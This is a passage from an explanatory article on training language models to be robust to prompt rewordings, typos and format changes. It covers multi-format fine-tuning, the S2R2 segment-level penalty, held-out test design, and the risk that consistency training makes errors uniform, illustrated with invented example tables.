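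| All formats for the 30% with the least consistent results | 90.15% | 17.75% | 19.69% |
| All formats for every question | 92.22% | 19.61% | 21.26% |

The multiple-choice model trained on as many examples as the two 30% models, a control that the code study lacked. The extra formats are therefore a more convincing explanation for the 30% models' better results than extra training is. Even so, the best model solved fewer than one question in five in all four formats.

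The figures are too high for at least one format, true-or-false questions. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of getting two or more of three paraphrases right, so it would count as solving half the questions. This inflates the count of solvable questions and makes the final column harder to interpret. The share solved in all four formats is the safer figure.

The model also trained on the four formats used in the test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, training on all formats raised accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions and from 62.14% to 62.28% on true-or-false questions. Training on multiple choice alone gave higher accuracy on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks.

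### Penalising changes in parts of an answer

A typo in the prompt can make a summary name the wrong drug while leaving the rest almost unchanged. A penalty averaged over the whole summary may barely reflect that error. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the answer into segments, usually at punctuation marks. Their method, S2R2, matches the segments for the clean and perturbed prompts and penalises the ones whose meaning changes most. It also limits the growth of the LoRA matrices, because large changes to them could amplify the effect of a perturbation.

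On summarisation tests, Li and colleagues report better robustness to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, with competitive scores on clean prompts. They also report that these gains carried over to other datasets better than the gains from methods that compare whole answers.

During training, S2R2 gives the model the same correct summary after the clean prompt and after the perturbed one, and penalizes differences between the model's internal vectors for each segment. It doesn't compare summaries that the model writes freely. Reducing the vector differences should make those summaries more alike, but a team still has to check their names, numbers and conclusions.

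### Testing on prompts the model hasn't practised

The main mistake in testing any of these methods is to use the same perturbations for training and testing. The test then measures how familiar the model is with those prompts. In this invented example, a team compares ordinary SFT with training on varied wordings:

| Test prompts | Trained on one prompt | Trained on varied wordings |
|---|---|---|
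| Clean | 84% | 84% |
| Wordings used in the varied training | 72% | 83% |
| New wordings | 72% | 79% |
| Typos, absent from both kinds of training | 73% | 74% |

Training on varied prompts appears to reduce the performance drop from 12 points to 1 on wordings seen in training. On new wordings, it reduces the drop from 12 points to 5, which is still useful. On prompts with typos, it makes almost no difference, reducing the drop from 11 points to 10.

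The published studies withheld different things:

| Test | New questions? | New wordings or formats? | New tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAFT | Yes | Yes, but from the same generated pool | No |
| *When Punctuation Matters*, main test | Yes | Drawn from the same set of format elements | No |
| *When Punctuation Matters*, outside training data | Yes | Drawn from the same set of format elements | Yes |
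| Multi-format training, main test | Yes | No, the same four formats | No |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these five tests used a kind of perturbation that was left out of training, such as typos after training on rewordings. The code study did, and the benefit didn't reliably carry over to the kinds left out.

A team should split its questions into training and test sets before writing variations, so that versions of the same question don't end up in both. Liu and colleagues did this for their four formats. The team should also remove near-duplicate prompts before the split and get some test prompts from another source, preferably real users. At least one kind of perturbation should appear only in the test. The test needs new tasks only if the tuned model will have to handle them.

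A team also needs two sets of held-out prompts, one for choosing the method, the number of prompts and the value of *K*, and another for the final test.

If an application has three fixed templates that users can't change, the team can train and test on those same templates, as long as the test questions don't appear in the training data. The results won't show whether the model can handle other templates.

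### Agreement on wrong answers

Any method that rewards agreement can also make errors more consistent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each. On 70 of them it is right in four wordings. On the other 30 it is right in two wordings and gives the same wrong answer in three. In this invented example, training makes it give its majority answer every time:

| | Before training | After training |
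|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 68% | 70% |
| Output consistency | 0% | 100% |
| Right in every wording | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong in every wording | 0% | 30% |

Average accuracy rises by two points after the training, which hides the harm on 30 questions. Users had a 40% chance of a right answer to each of these questions and now have none, even if they reword the question. The errors also become harder to notice, because a wrong answer looks reliable when it stays the same across wordings.

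Hejabi and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that a model's most frequent answer is more likely to be correct. This seems to hold for most of their datasets, since the average F1 score rose on nine of the 11. The most frequent answer can still be wrong for a whole class of questions, for instance if the model has learned an outdated rule. The training doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't reveal these errors. A team that uses such a method needs a test set with correct answers to count the questions that the model used to get right in some wordings but now gets wrong in all of them.
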